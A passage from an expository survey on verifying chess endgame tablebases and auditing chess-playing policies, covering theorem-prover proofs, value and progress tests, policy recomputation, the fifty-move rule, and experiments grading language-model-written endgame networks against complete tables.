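With large tables, people often compare summary counts instead of every entry. Nalimov and Wirth found the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would be worse off if it had to move, in every ending of up to five pieces. But mutual zugzwangs depend only on wins, draws and losses, so this comparison could not have detected the distances that Wirth's program made slightly too long.

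In May 2026, de Man made a more detailed comparison, using the statistics for four knights against two rooks. His syzygy figures were identical to Bourzutschky's, except that de Man counted distances in single moves and Bourzutschky in full moves. With White to move, the table has 59,408,961,325 wins, 221,896,147,707 draws and 13,372,865,143 losses. An ordinary bug in either generator would almost certainly have changed at least one of these figures. Errors that cancel out in the totals are possible but unlikely.

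The comparison would not reveal an error that both programs shared. If they took the results of captures from the same seven-piece tables, a mistake there could appear in both. Both could also simplify the rules in the same way. All the chess tables that Hurd and Haworth surveyed leave out castling, so none would help with a 1967 study by A. O. Herbstman in which White draws by castling. This table also has no pawns, so agreement on it does not test the parts of the generator that deal with them.

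### Proving a table from the laws of chess

In 2005, Hurd instead proved that a set of tables followed from the written laws of chess. He used HOL4, a theorem prover, which accepts a statement only if it can be derived using a small set of logical rules. HOL4 requires the laws to be written in higher-order logic, a formal language that can describe sets and functions as well as individual objects. For example, the official article on the rook becomes a formula requiring two different squares on the same file or rank, and another formula requires the squares between them to be empty. About sixty such definitions cover chess without pawns or castling.

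Hurd then defined the sets of positions that White can win within n moves, as in retrograde analysis. Listing millions of positions in a theorem was not feasible, so he represented each set as a binary decision diagram. A square takes six bits, so 24 bits describe a position with four given pieces and a given side to move. The diagram tests these bits in a fixed order to determine whether the position is in the set. It stores identical parts only once, so it can be much smaller than a list.

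The order of the bits greatly affects the running time. For king and rook against king and rook, Hurd's computation took 1,514 seconds when he kept each piece's bits together and 543 seconds when he interleaved the bits of different pieces.

The program started from checkmate and computed each new set of positions from the last, while HOL4 checked that the result followed from the definitions. For the rook endgame, Hurd proved that if White can win with Black to move, White can do so within sixteen moves. A second theorem gives a position in which White needs all sixteen. Solving all the pawnless endings of up to four pieces took a little over five hours on a desktop computer and 82.7 million basic inference steps.

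These tables can serve as a reference for other programs. They contain the mates with two knights that FEG had missed: 240 checkmates and 1,232 positions with mate in one, counting the knights as different pieces. They also agree with Nalimov's results, and their rook-endgame counts match those Garrido Merchán computed in 2026. But the method has not gone beyond four pieces, because the diagrams do not compress chess positions well enough.

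Hurd and Haworth thought that a better route to large tables was to prove the generator itself correct, although in 2009 they considered this too much work for anything short of critical infrastructure. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* took this route in 2023 for a general class of finite games. Coq is another theorem prover, and the program stores each winning position with its winner and distance. The proof identifies conditions that hold at the start and that every round preserves, such as that all shorter wins are already in the table. It ends in four theorems:

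1. If the table gives a winner and a distance n, that player can force a win in n single moves and no fewer.
2. Every position with such a win has that entry.
3. Every position without an entry is a draw.
4. Every draw is without an entry.

Together, the theorems rule out false entries and missing wins. The author used the program to solve a Roman board game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. Chess would require changes, because the program builds one table for all positions at once and doesn't exploit symmetry. The author thought that even with those changes, the current approach would probably not be feasible beyond four pieces.

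A proof can also cover a policy without using a table. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, proved that a strategy of seven rules always wins the rook endgame. They first tested it against every possible defence, which took five seconds and exposed bugs in their code. The corrected strategy needs at most 33 moves, about twice as many as perfect play. Their main proof, written in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, is much like the argument from distances. Once the main phase begins, every three moves either shrink the area left to the black king or bring the white king closer to a key square. With an extra rule for very small boards, the proof covers every square board from four by four upwards, which no finite collection of tables could do.

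### What a proof still takes on trust

Leslie-Hurd, the same Hurd under a later name, writes that someone testing a program must ask whether they have tested enough, while someone proving it correct must ask whether the model is faithful to the real thing. In a proof about chess, the model is the written definition of the rules, and the theorem prover cannot check whether that definition matches the real game.

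Hurd's definitions of chess show how easily such definitions could go wrong. He represented squares as pairs of whole numbers, so he had to add a condition that all pieces are on the board. Without it, Hurd notes, he would have defined chess on an infinite board. People have to check these definitions by reading them, so for the knight's move he chose a longer formula over a more elegant one that readers would have had to stop and think about to see that it was correct.

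Programs often use simplified rules to run faster, but the simplifications can introduce errors. In the rook endgame, only the white king can block the rook's attack on the black king, so a program checking for blocks can ignore all other pieces. The same shortcut would be wrong in other endings. Janičić and colleagues therefore defined the general rules separately, without pawns or castling, and proved that their simplified version agreed with the general one. They stress that their results still depend on the basic definitions being correct.

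The theorem prover and the computer must also work correctly. In a prover like HOL4, every proof has to pass through a small central program, typically a few hundred lines long, so bugs in most of the other software can't let a false theorem through. Haworth lists the hardware, the logic engine and the system that runs it as remaining assumptions. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro set out to verify the program that checks proofs in Lean, another theorem prover, and found a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false proof. The project led to a fix.

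Several recent projects use proof assistants to verify results about games. *Chess in Lean 4* has an incomplete version of the rules but can prove forced wins from single positions, such as a mate in two by Paul Morphy. *Galois Energy Games* (2025) includes a proof in Isabelle/HOL that an algorithm for games with limited resources always finishes and gives the right answer. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a trading card game using an unverified Python program to propose solutions and Lean to check them with exact fractions. Some of these checks go through Lean's small central program, while others run as compiled code, which is faster but requires trusting more software.

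The same division of work would work for chess tables that store distances. The generator could remain unverified, and the proof would only have to cover a checker that lists the legal moves and compares the entries. For op1, that checker would still have to check about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions.

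## Testing moves: keeping the result and making progress

An auditor with a reliable table can grade a player's moves one at a time. The simplest check is the value test from the first section, by which a move a passes in state s when

−v(T(s, a)) = v(s),

where T(s, a) is the state after the move. The left side is never larger than the right, so any move that fails costs the mover something.

### What passing the value test guarantees

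Suppose White follows a policy that passes the value test in every state where White is to move. Let w(s) be the value of s from White's point of view, so that w(s) = v(s) on White's turn and −v(s) on Black's.

White's moves leave w unchanged because they all pass the test. Black's moves can't lower w, because the value of a state with Black to move is already the value after Black's best move. So w never falls. If White starts in a drawn state, the game never reaches a state that is lost for White. If White starts in a won state, White can still force a win at every later point. This holds against every opponent, because the proof doesn't depend on how Black plays.

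Gomboc and Shelton rely on this guarantee in *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization*. Their compressed tables store only wins, draws and losses, because that is enough to keep a program from moving into a position with a worse result.

In a lost state, where v(s) = −1, every legal move leaves the opponent with a forced win, so every legal move passes the test. An auditor who counts these states will report too high a pass rate. Garrido Merchán treated them separately when checking a network for Nim, in which players take objects from piles and whoever takes the last one wins. Of the 511 unfinished states, 63 were forced losses, and in those he required only that the network choose a legal move.

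For some games, an auditor needs only the value test. Every move in Connect Four adds a disc, so no position can repeat and the game must end. At the end, w is the result, and since w never fell, White gets at least the result that was available at the start. The same is true of Nim, because every move removes objects. But chess pieces can return to earlier squares, so White can keep a result available without ever reaching it.

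### A player that passes every test and never mates

This can happen even in the seven-position game solved earlier. White's only real choice there is at W2, where it can move to B1, B2 or B3. Moving to B1 wins quickly, and moving to B3 gives up the win. Suppose White always moves to B2.

B2 is lost for Black, so the move passes. White's other positions, W1 and W3, have one legal move each, and those moves also pass, so this policy passes the value test everywhere. But from B2 Black can return to W2, where White will move to B2 again. The game can keep repeating these two positions without White ever giving mate, even though White can force it at every turn. Under the repetition rule of chess, Black could claim a draw when W2 occurred for the third time.

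A careless opponent would not expose the fault. If Black went from B2 to W1 instead, White would mate on the next move.

*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* defines wins inductively, because a win must end after finitely many steps, and draws coinductively, because a draw may cycle forever. A policy that passes the value test therefore does everything necessary in a drawn position, but in a won position it may keep the win without making progress toward completing it.

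The same gap appears in more general problems. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) considers the attractor, the set of states from which a player can force a win. A strategy that stays inside the attractor keeps the win possible but doesn't necessarily reach it. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) deals with a single decision-maker who faces chance instead of an opponent. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both "thrifty", meaning that its actions conserve the best achievable probability of success, and "equalizing", meaning roughly that the conserved probability eventually turns into actual success. The player who shuttles between W2 and B2 is thrifty but not equalizing.

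Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a version of this problem in a release that could look up wins, draws and losses but no distances. The release could look up only positions immediately after a capture or a pawn move, and had to evaluate all others itself. The lookups made Leela stronger on average, but it often played endgames strangely and sometimes lost them. For example, with seven pieces left and a 99 per cent estimated chance of winning, it might give away material to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won, because the table's 100 per cent was higher. That move passes the value test, but Leela then had to win a harder position without the table's help, so the missing distances can't explain all its later errors.

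### The progress test

The auditor can also check distances to rule out endless circling. In a state that White can win, a move by White passes the progress test if it reduces d(s), the distance to mate counted in single moves. Drawn states have no distance to mate, so the auditor still uses the value test there.

A player that passes the progress test as White in every won state forces mate, for the same reason that a table with consistent distances can be trusted. White's moves lower the distance because they pass the test, and Black's moves always lower it, so from a state with d(s) = n the game must reach checkmate within n single moves. *Strategy Iteration using Non-Deterministic Strategies for Solving Parity Games* (2008) gives the general argument that if a strategy always lowers the number of steps to the target, play can't return to an earlier state and must reach the target.

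In the seven-position game, d(W2) = 3 and d(B2) = 4. The move to B2, which caused the endless circling, therefore fails the progress test, while the move to B1 passes because d(B1) = 2.

When White is to move, d(s) is one more than the smallest distance among the next states, so no move can lower the distance by more than one, and any move that lowers it must be one of the fastest. A policy that passes the test everywhere therefore mates as quickly as possible from every won position. This is far more than most people would ask of a chess player, since someone who mates in eight moves when six were enough has still won.

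Janičić and colleagues' strategy for the rook endgame has been proved to always win, but it can take about twice as many moves as perfect play, so some of its moves must fail the progress test. An auditor who treated each failure as an error would reject a winning strategy.

A small change to the seven-position game shows why the auditor can't fix this by relaxing the test. Suppose Black's move from B2 to W2 is replaced with a move to a new position, W4, from which White can move only to B1. The distances at W2 and B2 are still 3 and 4. If White again goes from W2 to B2, Black's longest defence is to move to W4. White then moves to B1, Black moves to W1, and White mates. White still wins by force, but the win takes five single moves instead of three.

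So the same move, with the same distances before and after it, leads to a win in one game and repeats positions forever in the other, depending on the policy's later moves. A test that uses only the stored distances before and after a single move cannot distinguish the two cases.

A different measure of progress can help. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* includes a proof that any measure works if it falls by at least one at every step and stays non-negative until the target is reached. Its starting value then limits how long the game can last. Janičić and colleagues found such a measure for their strategy by hand. Nobody is likely to find one by inspection for a network with millions of weights, but a computer can calculate the right measure directly.

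### Fixing the policy and recomputing the game

The auditor treats the policy as part of the rules. In each state with White to move, the auditor deletes every legal move except the one the policy chooses. Black keeps all legal moves. The auditor then solves this smaller game by retrograde analysis.

Janičić and colleagues describe the procedure for a set of positions with White to move:

1. Mark every position in which the policy's move gives checkmate.
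2. Mark every other position in which Black has at least one legal reply to the policy's move and all the replies lead to marked positions.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

Requiring Black to have at least one reply excludes stalemates, as in ordinary retrograde analysis. The set needs to be closed only under the policy's moves and Black's replies, because White's other moves no longer matter.

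The policy forces mate from exactly the marked positions. A position marked in the first step is mate in one, and one marked in the k-th round is mate within k moves, whatever Black does. If a position is still unmarked when the procedure stops, the policy's move there either stalemates Black or lets Black reply by moving to another unmarked position or out of the endgame without a win for White. Black can choose such a reply every time, so the policy cannot force mate from there.

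Here is what happens to the original seven-position game if White always goes from W2 to B2:

| Position | Best play by both sides | White's policy fixed |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | White wins | White wins |
| B1 | White wins | White wins |
| W2 | White wins | draw |
| B2 | White wins | draw |
| W3 | draw | draw |
| B3 | draw | draw |

The two rows that differ are the positions where the policy fails to win a won game. In the altered game with W4, the same procedure marks W2 and B2 as wins.

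The recomputation also gives each marked position a new distance, the length of the longest game Black can force against this policy. This distance falls with every move, so it is the right measure of the policy's progress. The ordinary progress test gives wrong results for policies that win slowly because its distances assume perfect play by White.

Janičić and colleagues needed only about a hundred lines of code and half a day of programming for the rook endgame. The procedure uses only the rules and the policy's moves, not the original table. The table still matters for interpreting the output, because an unmarked position could be one that nobody can win.

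A player that chooses among moves at random is harder to check. Janičić and colleagues allow a strategy to permit several moves in one position and count the position as won only if every permitted move leads to a win. This guarantees a win from every position counted as won, but it can exclude positions that the player usually wins. Suppose White tosses a coin at W2 to choose between B1 and B2. White could circle, so the procedure leaves W2 unmarked. Yet White would have to choose B2 twice in a row before Black could claim a draw by repetition, so White wins three games in four. Without the repetition rule, White would win with probability one. To calculate such probabilities in general, the auditor must solve a Markov decision process in which Black makes the decisions and White's choices are the chance events.

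The main drawback of recomputation is that it can't work from a sample. The value and progress tests check each move separately, so an auditor can apply them to ten thousand positions drawn from a table of trillions. To mark a single position as won, recomputation needs the policy's move in every position that could follow. Covering all 5 × 10¹⁴ positions in op1 would take about sixteen years, even with a network that produced a million moves per second. An auditor interested in one starting position can restrict the work to the positions that Black can reach against the policy, which may be far fewer.

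### Two chess networks with hand-set weights

Garrido Merchán's experiments of November 2026 show how much the results of these tests can differ. He asked a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which could run code while it worked, to write networks for two endgames: king and rook against king, and king and queen against king. Like the Connect Four networks, these were not trained, so the results give little evidence of how often trained players make mistakes. They are useful here because he checked the networks against complete tables in every position with the stronger side to move.

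Each network takes the squares of the three pieces as input and scores every possible move without searching through continuations. Immediate checkmate scores highest. Lower-ranked rules cover avoiding stalemate, confining the lone king with the rook or queen when that is safe, and bringing up the other king. The queen network also calculates exactly which moves the lone king would have after each candidate move, which makes it much larger, with about 38.9 million weights compared with 2.4 million for the rook network.

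Garrido Merchán also had each network play 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the reply that was worst for the network. He stopped the rook games after forty moves and the queen games after thirty, which is three times the most that perfect play can need.

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Positions checked | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Legal move chosen | 100% | 100% |
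| Mate in one played when available | 84.9% (1,284 of 1,512) | 100% (2,448 of 2,448) |
| Progress test passed | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games ending in mate | 0.57% | 9.13% |
| Most common failure | rook lost for nothing (58.5% of games) | move limit reached (90.87% of games) |

The queen network never allowed an avoidable stalemate or an unforced capture of its queen, either in the 144,508 positions or in the 3,000 games. It therefore passes the value test everywhere. Every position with the queen's side to move is a forced win, so the lone king can draw only if it is stalemated or can take the queen at once. Otherwise, the king's reply leaves the queen's side to move in another won position. The queen network is therefore a real counterpart of the player who shuttles between W2 and B2. It never gives away a win, but it mated in only 274 of its 3,000 games.

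The rook network did worse on both counts. It gave up the win in most of its games by losing the rook, and another 40.9 per cent reached the move limit. The value test alone would have caught the lost rooks but not the lack of progress.

Garrido Merchán attributes the rook network's failure to compounding, since a player that makes progress on one move in fourteen will hardly ever make sixteen good moves in a row. Compounding probably explains part of the failure, but a win rate can't be calculated from a pass rate this way. A slow strategy can fail the progress test often and still win every game. A policy that passes in nearly every position can also rarely win, if most games lead to the few positions where it goes in circles. The move limit adds to the problem because it treats a slow win and an endless cycle alike. Recomputing the game with the network's moves fixed would distinguish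 the two.

Improving the score on single moves didn't reliably improve the play, either. While building the rook network, Garrido Merchán found that a higher weight on giving check made it better at immediate tactics but lengthened its games, because many checks don't drive the king anywhere useful. He also had the same model write two rook networks, each in a single attempt and without running any code. One of the two prompts included an instruction to trace five positions by hand. On a sample of 20,000 positions, the network written with this instruction made progress in 5.62 per cent and the other in 6.56 per cent.

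Playing out whole games can reveal errors that a check of single moves misses. In a separate attempt by Sonnet 5, both the network and the program checking it treated the capture of an undefended rook as illegal, so checking every position for illegal moves did not expose the mistake. Sonnet 5 found it only when it simulated full games.

### Beating one defender and beating every defence

Simulated games have the same weakness as any win rate, in that the result depends on the opponent. A perfect defender from a table isn't always the hardest opponent, because it delays mate for as long as possible on the assumption that White will also play perfectly. Suppose Black can choose between a position five single moves from mate, which White's policy handles well, and one three single moves from mate, in which the policy blunders its rook. The perfect defender picks the first and loses, although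 a weaker-looking defender would draw by picking the second.

In another attempt in Garrido Merchán's study, Claude Opus 5, a different Anthropic model, wrote its own networks for the same endgames. Against every possible defence, these networks forced mate from 8.66 per cent of the rook positions and 29.16 per cent of the queen positions. Against a single defender, they mated from 61.79 per cent of the rook positions and 54.41 per cent of the queen positions.

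The size of these gaps should be treated with some caution, because Garrido Merchán warns that the two sets of figures are not on the same scale, and he calls the single defender "search-based" in his text but "optimal" in his table. The direction of the gaps is certain, though. A policy that forces mate from a position against every defence will beat any particular defender from there, but a policy that beats one defender may still fail against another. When both tests cover the same positions and allow the same number of moves, the result against one defender can overstate how often the policy forces mate but not understate it.

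A network's results can depend heavily on the defender. A rook network written by the model Grok 4.7 mated a randomly moving king in 78.5 per cent of games and a perfect defender in 2.5 per cent.

Opus 5 also made a second pair of networks, which read the distance to mate from a table stored in their weights. These mated from every position, in at most sixteen moves with the rook and ten with the queen, as the proof of the progress test predicts for a policy that always lowers the distance. The result also shows that a network can play these endgames perfectly without search, at least if someone first solves them and stores the answers in its weights.

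Garrido Merchán concludes that without such a table, scoring moves by a list of local rules is the wrong way to encode a plan, however many rules the list has. The strategy of Janičić and colleagues is strong evidence against this, because it also applies a short list of rules in a fixed order, and it forces mate from all 175,168 positions. Most of its rules concern only the position right after White's move: whether the rook is safe, whether it separates the kings, whether the black king has less space. No rule looks further ahead than a mate on White's next move. One rule, which shrinks the black king's space, decides the move in 116,504 of the positions.

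A network of the same general kind should be able to compute those rules, since each involves only three pieces and a few moves on a fixed board. So the failures probably come more from the rules the language models chose than from the lack of search. Once the strategy's main phase begins, White never gives back space already taken from the black king, which is why many locally sensible moves add up to a mate. Garrido Merchán partly agrees, noting that the 8.66 per cent applies to one particular set of rules and does not limit what a better set could achieve.

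## The fixed goal: mate, draw rules and fallible opponents

The tests in the last section all assumed that the goal was checkmate, in any number of moves, against the best possible defence. Tournament players must also make progress before the opponent can claim a draw, and they often hope for mistakes that a perfect opponent would never make. A move can be right for one of these goals and wrong for another, so a grade from a table means little unless the reader knows which goal the table's builder chose.

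### Three distances to a win

Besides distance to mate, table builders use two other distances. As Lichess defines them, distance to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. Distance to zeroing is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win. It is called zeroing because captures and pawn moves reset the fifty-move rule's count to zero. Distance to zeroing is never longer than distance to conversion, which is never longer than distance to mate. In endings without pawns, the distances to conversion and zeroing are equal.

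Haworth's *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* gives a position in which the result depends on which distance a program minimises. White has a king on a8, a queen on c3 and a pawn on a6, and Black has a king on h7 and a queen on g4. Both sides have made 49 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A program that minimises distance to mate or distance to conversion plays the king to b8, and Black then makes one more move and claims a draw. A program that minimises distance to zeroing pushes the pawn to a7, which resets the count and wins.

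But minimising distance to zeroing can also turn a win into a draw. In another of Haworth's positions, White has a queen and two bishops against a knight and can mate in four moves. The quickest way to reset the count is to put the queen next to the black king, which has to take it. Two bishops can still beat a knight from there, so the sacrifice passes the value test for checkmate at any length. But White now needs 52 moves to reach the next capture, and Black can claim a draw before then.

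Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth conclude in *Chess endgames* that distance to mate, the most widely used measure at the time, is not the most effective for practical play. The two positions above suggest that no distance measure is reliable under the fifty-move rule unless the tablebase's builder accounts for it.

### When a win becomes a draw

The fifty-move rule changes the value of some positions from a win to a draw, because the forced win needs more than fifty moves between one capture or pawn move and the next. Huntington and Haworth (2015), in *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule*, computed how often this happens. The rule spoils no wins in endings with fewer than five pieces. With two bishops against a knight, it spoils 21 per cent of White's wins when White is to move and 48 per cent when Black is to move. If Black has a second knight, the figures rise to 50 and 71 per cent. In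 many other five-piece endings, the share is well below one per cent.

Ronald de Man's Syzygy tables store distance to zeroing under the fifty-move rule, counting only captures and pawn moves that leave a win within the rule as progress. Haworth (2014), in *Chess Endgame News*, gives an example in which White has a king on b5, a queen on h6 and a pawn on b6 against a king on f2 and a queen on d4. Pushing the pawn keeps a forced win, but one that is too slow for the rule, so an auditor would accept the push only if the goal ignored the rule. Under the rule, White should play the queen to g5, and may then need 99 single moves to reach a safe capture or pawn move.

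Under the fifty-move rule, the board and the side to move no longer determine the value by themselves. A state becomes a pair (s, c), where s is the board and the side to move, and c is the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move. A capture or pawn move leads to (s′, 0), and any other move leads to (s′, c + 1). If c reaches 100 without checkmate, the state counts as a draw, assuming the player who benefits claims it.

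The counter c can greatly change the distance to mate. Huntington and Haworth give a position with two white pawns against one black pawn in which White, to move, can mate in nine moves if c is 0. If c is 99, White has to move a pawn immediately, and the win takes 138 moves. In another position, with two knights against a pawn, the distance to mate has 25 different values depending on c.

Adding the counter multiplies the number of states by about a hundred, but it makes the value test stronger. No state can now occur twice, because the counter rises with every move except captures and pawn moves, which can't be undone. As in Connect Four, every game must end, so a player that passes the value test in every state will win its won games. A player that circles forever in the simpler game must now fail the test at some point, when one more idle move turns the win into a draw.

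Syzygy divides positions into five classes instead of storing a hundred entries for each one: wins, wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws, ordinary draws, losses that the rule turns into draws, and losses. These classes assume that the counter starts at zero. For a position in the first class with stored distance d, the program reading the table can work out the result for any other counter value c, because the position is still won exactly when c + d is at most 100.

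Ignoring the counter can make perfect play look like a blunder. Haworth follows a game with two knights against a pawn in which White needs 120 single moves to force a pawn move, so the rule makes it a draw. After 18 single moves of best play, the table gives a distance of 102 and still classes the position as a win spoiled by the rule. After 20, the distance is 100 and the table classes it as a real win. An auditor comparing these entries without the counter would wrongly conclude that Black had thrown away a draw. The position is still a draw because the 20 moves already played count towards the rule's limit, which brings White's total to 120.

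### Repetition also depends on history

Tables can leave out the repetition rule because a perfect winner never repeats a position. But a learned player may make moves without progress before it finds the right plan, and earlier positions can then count toward a draw by repetition.

Suppose White has already reached a certain winning position twice without making progress. White now arrives at a new position in which the only winning move leads back to that earlier one. If White plays that move, Black can claim a draw. The table lists the new position as won, but with this history it is a draw.

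One number is enough to track the fifty-move rule, but the repetition rule requires the whole list of positions since the last capture or pawn move. No table could have an entry for every such list. An auditor can instead keep a record of each game and check it for repetitions, but this covers only the games played.

### How FIDE kept changing the goal

The fifty-move limit is a convention. Haworth traces it to Ruy López, who suggested it in 1561. The rules of the 1883 London tournament were the first to restart the count after a capture or a pawn move. In 1974 FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed exceptions for particular endings. It later set a limit of 100 moves for two knights against a pawn (1978), for the blocked ending of rook and pawn against bishop and pawn (1982), and for rook and bishop against rook (1984).

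Ken Thompson's tables then revealed many more long wins. FIDE replaced the 100-move limits with a 75-move limit for six endings, among them two bishops against a knight. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found that a win with rook and bishop against two knights can take 223 moves to convert. In 1992 FIDE stopped adjusting the limits to fit new discoveries and restored the fifty-move limit for all endings. The record soon rose to 243 moves, with rook and knight against two knights.

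The longest wins with two bishops against a knight need 66 moves to reach a capture. They were therefore draws under the original limit, wins under the 75-move limit, and draws again from 1992. A correct table of distances to mate would have stayed correct throughout, but its list of wins would have matched the tournament rules only while the limit was 75 moves. The Syzygy tables match the current limit, but a new limit would make some of their entries wrong.

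Haworth proposed storing the smallest k for which a position can be won under a k-move rule, so that one table would work for any limit. His published formulas for computing k were incorrect, and he issued a correction in 2001.

Which rule a table should follow is partly a matter of opinion. Huntington and Haworth regard the fifty-move limit as a rule for running games, not as part of chess itself, and would like very long wins to stand when a computer with a table demonstrates them. But tournament organisers have schedules to keep, and defenders get tired. The fifty-move rule only gives players the right to claim a draw, so a win that it should spoil can still succeed if the opponent forgets to claim. A mandatory 75-move rule now backs up the fifty-move rule.

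### Equal draws that are not equally hard

In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw gets the same grade, and no distance separates them. Yet one may leave the opponent an easy choice, while another leaves a single safe reply among many losing ones. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, noted that a question mark after a move can mean the move made the result worse, but an exclamation mark can't mean it made the result better, because no move can turn a lost position into a draw or a win. The praise must refer to something psychological, such as the problems the move sets for the opponent.

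Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured how often people go wrong in positions of up to six pieces. They used about 200 million online games, mostly between amateurs, and a million tournament games between strong players. They discarded lost positions, which left 24.6 million online decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions. They counted any move that failed the value test as a blunder.

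The best simple predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called the blunder potential, β. If a player is r times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

β / (r − (r − 1)β).

This formula fitted the data well with r at about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, it gives error rates of about 6 per cent and 1 per cent respectively.

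Blunders depended more on the position than on the player. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, erred more often in positions where about 90 per cent of legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where about 30 per cent were. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders in a sample of online decisions, half of which were blunders. It was right 75 per cent of the time using features of the position, 55 per cent using the players' ratings, and 53 per cent using the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position's features did not improve its accuracy. Ratings were more useful for comparing players in the same position, where they alone gave 62 per cent accuracy. In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

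These results suggest choosing between drawing moves by how likely the opponent is to reply with a losing move, which can differ greatly between moves with the same grade. Suppose that one of the opponent's twenty replies loses after one move, and eighteen lose after another. For the online players, the formula puts the chance of an immediate losing reply at about 0.3 per cent in the first case and 38 per cent in the second. The formula describes averages, so it can mislead in a particular position, for example when the only safe reply is an obvious recapture.

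### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

A player willing to gamble can go further and choose a move that is worse against perfect play. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, tested this idea in the queen against rook ending. The side with the rook is usually lost, but it may survive long enough to draw by the fifty-move rule.

He first worked out when such a gamble could help the defender. Suppose the trick move loses the defender x moves against perfect play, and the attacker's likely mistake gives back y moves. If x is at least y, even a successful trick leaves the defender no better off than the best move followed by a perfect reply. So the trick can help only if x is smaller than y and the attacker falls for it often enough.

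Jansen then had human players, from amateurs to an international master, and one chess computer play the side with the queen against several programs. Some programs chose only moves the table listed as optimal. Others could give up a few moves to reach positions that looked difficult, on the assumption that people favour checks and attacks.

In the first series, the attackers wasted an average of 0.99 moves per turn against an optimal program and 1.36 against one that used tricks. But the trick program also gave up moves of its own, which reduced the second figure to a net 0.94. In the second series, the attackers wasted 0.95 moves per turn against the optimal program and 1.28 against the trick program, or 0.99 net. A perfect move brings the win one move closer, so a net waste of one move per turn means no progress. The tricks caused more mistakes but, on average, gave up about as many moves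 as they gained. With five attackers in each series, the experiment could not have detected a small advantage.

One trick did work as intended. Black, in check, could move the king to g6, which was optimal and left White with five best replies out of thirty. The program instead moved it to f6, which gave up one move but left White with only one best reply, a quiet king move. The international master, playing White, attacked the rook with the queen instead and lost four moves, so Black gained three moves overall.

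In *Reference fallible endgame play*, Haworth (2003) built a more general model of imperfect opponents, using a range of artificial players that choose moves at random but favour better ones according to a skill level k. In the version he used, each winning move has a weight of about d^−k, where d is the remaining distance to conversion. At k = 0, all moves are equally likely. At k = 1, a move that leaves a win in five is twice as likely as one that leaves a win in ten, and at k = 20 it is about a million times as likely. As k grows without limit, the player becomes perfect.

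Haworth used this model to study the 1977 games in which Walter Browne, with a queen, tried to beat Thompson's program Belle, which defended with a rook and played from a table. In both games, perfect play would have won the rook in 31 moves. Browne failed to win the first game within fifty moves, then won the second on the fiftieth. Haworth started by treating every whole-number skill level from 0 to 50 as equally likely, adjusted the probabilities after each of Browne's moves, and arrived at a skill level of roughly 20.

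Belle apparently chose at random among moves with the same distance. At one point in the second game, it had four rook moves that were equally good according to the table. In Haworth's model, one was best against opponents below a skill level of 16, another between 16 and 35, and a third above 35, while the fourth was never best. Choosing well at all such points would have gained Belle about a quarter of a move on average, which might have mattered in a game that Browne won with no moves to spare. Andrist and Haworth later applied the same model to two bishops against a knight in *Deeper model endgame analysis*.

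Haworth also tested Jansen's king move to f6 and found that it helps only against players with a skill level below about 2.7, far weaker than Browne. Yet an international master had fallen for it. Haworth's model assumes that players respond only to results and distances, while Jansen's program assumed that people are drawn to checks and threats. One success is too little evidence to show which assumption is better, but it shows that the best move can depend on assumptions about the opponent that no table contains.

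### What a departure from the table can mean

When a learned player departs from the table, it may have made a mistake or be pursuing a different goal. In the first example, pushing the pawn to a7 fails the progress test for distance to mate, even though it is the only move that still wins under the fifty-move rule. The table records only the consequences of each move under one goal, so it can't show why the player chose a move.

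Even a move that gives away a draw can be reasonable. Suppose a safe move wins 5 per cent of the time and otherwise draws, while a risky one wins 30 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. If a draw is worth half a point, the safe move averages 0.525 points and the risky move 0.30. But a player who must win to finish first in a tournament should choose the risky move.

An auditor can look for evidence of another goal by grading the same moves against tables that measure different distances. If most of the apparent errors disappear under one table, the player is probably pursuing something close to the goal that table measures. The auditor can also keep the board fixed and change only the move counter. A player that pushes a pawn when the counter is nearly full, but moves the king when the counter is at zero, is evidently responding to the fifty-move rule.

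Such explanations are worth little if someone invents them after seeing the moves, because almost any blunder can be explained as a trap for a weak enough opponent. The auditor therefore needs to fix the rules and the value of each result beforehand, much as designers of aircraft collision-avoidance tables have to set a penalty for each unwanted outcome. If the aim is a guaranteed result against every opponent, a move that fails the value test under the agreed rules gives up that guarantee, whether it was a blunder or a gamble.

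## What audits of trained players have found

Even without a table, self-play shows that the strongest programs make mistakes. Two perfect players would always get the same result from the same starting position, but when AlphaZero-style programs play themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Haque, Husna and colleagues make this argument in their talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, then turn to endgames, where a table can show which moves were wrong. Such checks predate today's neural players. Romein and Bal solved the board game awari in 2002 and used the solution to grade two leading programs from the 2000 Computer Olympiad. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time, though people had thought both nearly perfect.

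The chess audits described here use the value test, so a move counts as a mistake only if it gives away a win or a draw.

### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

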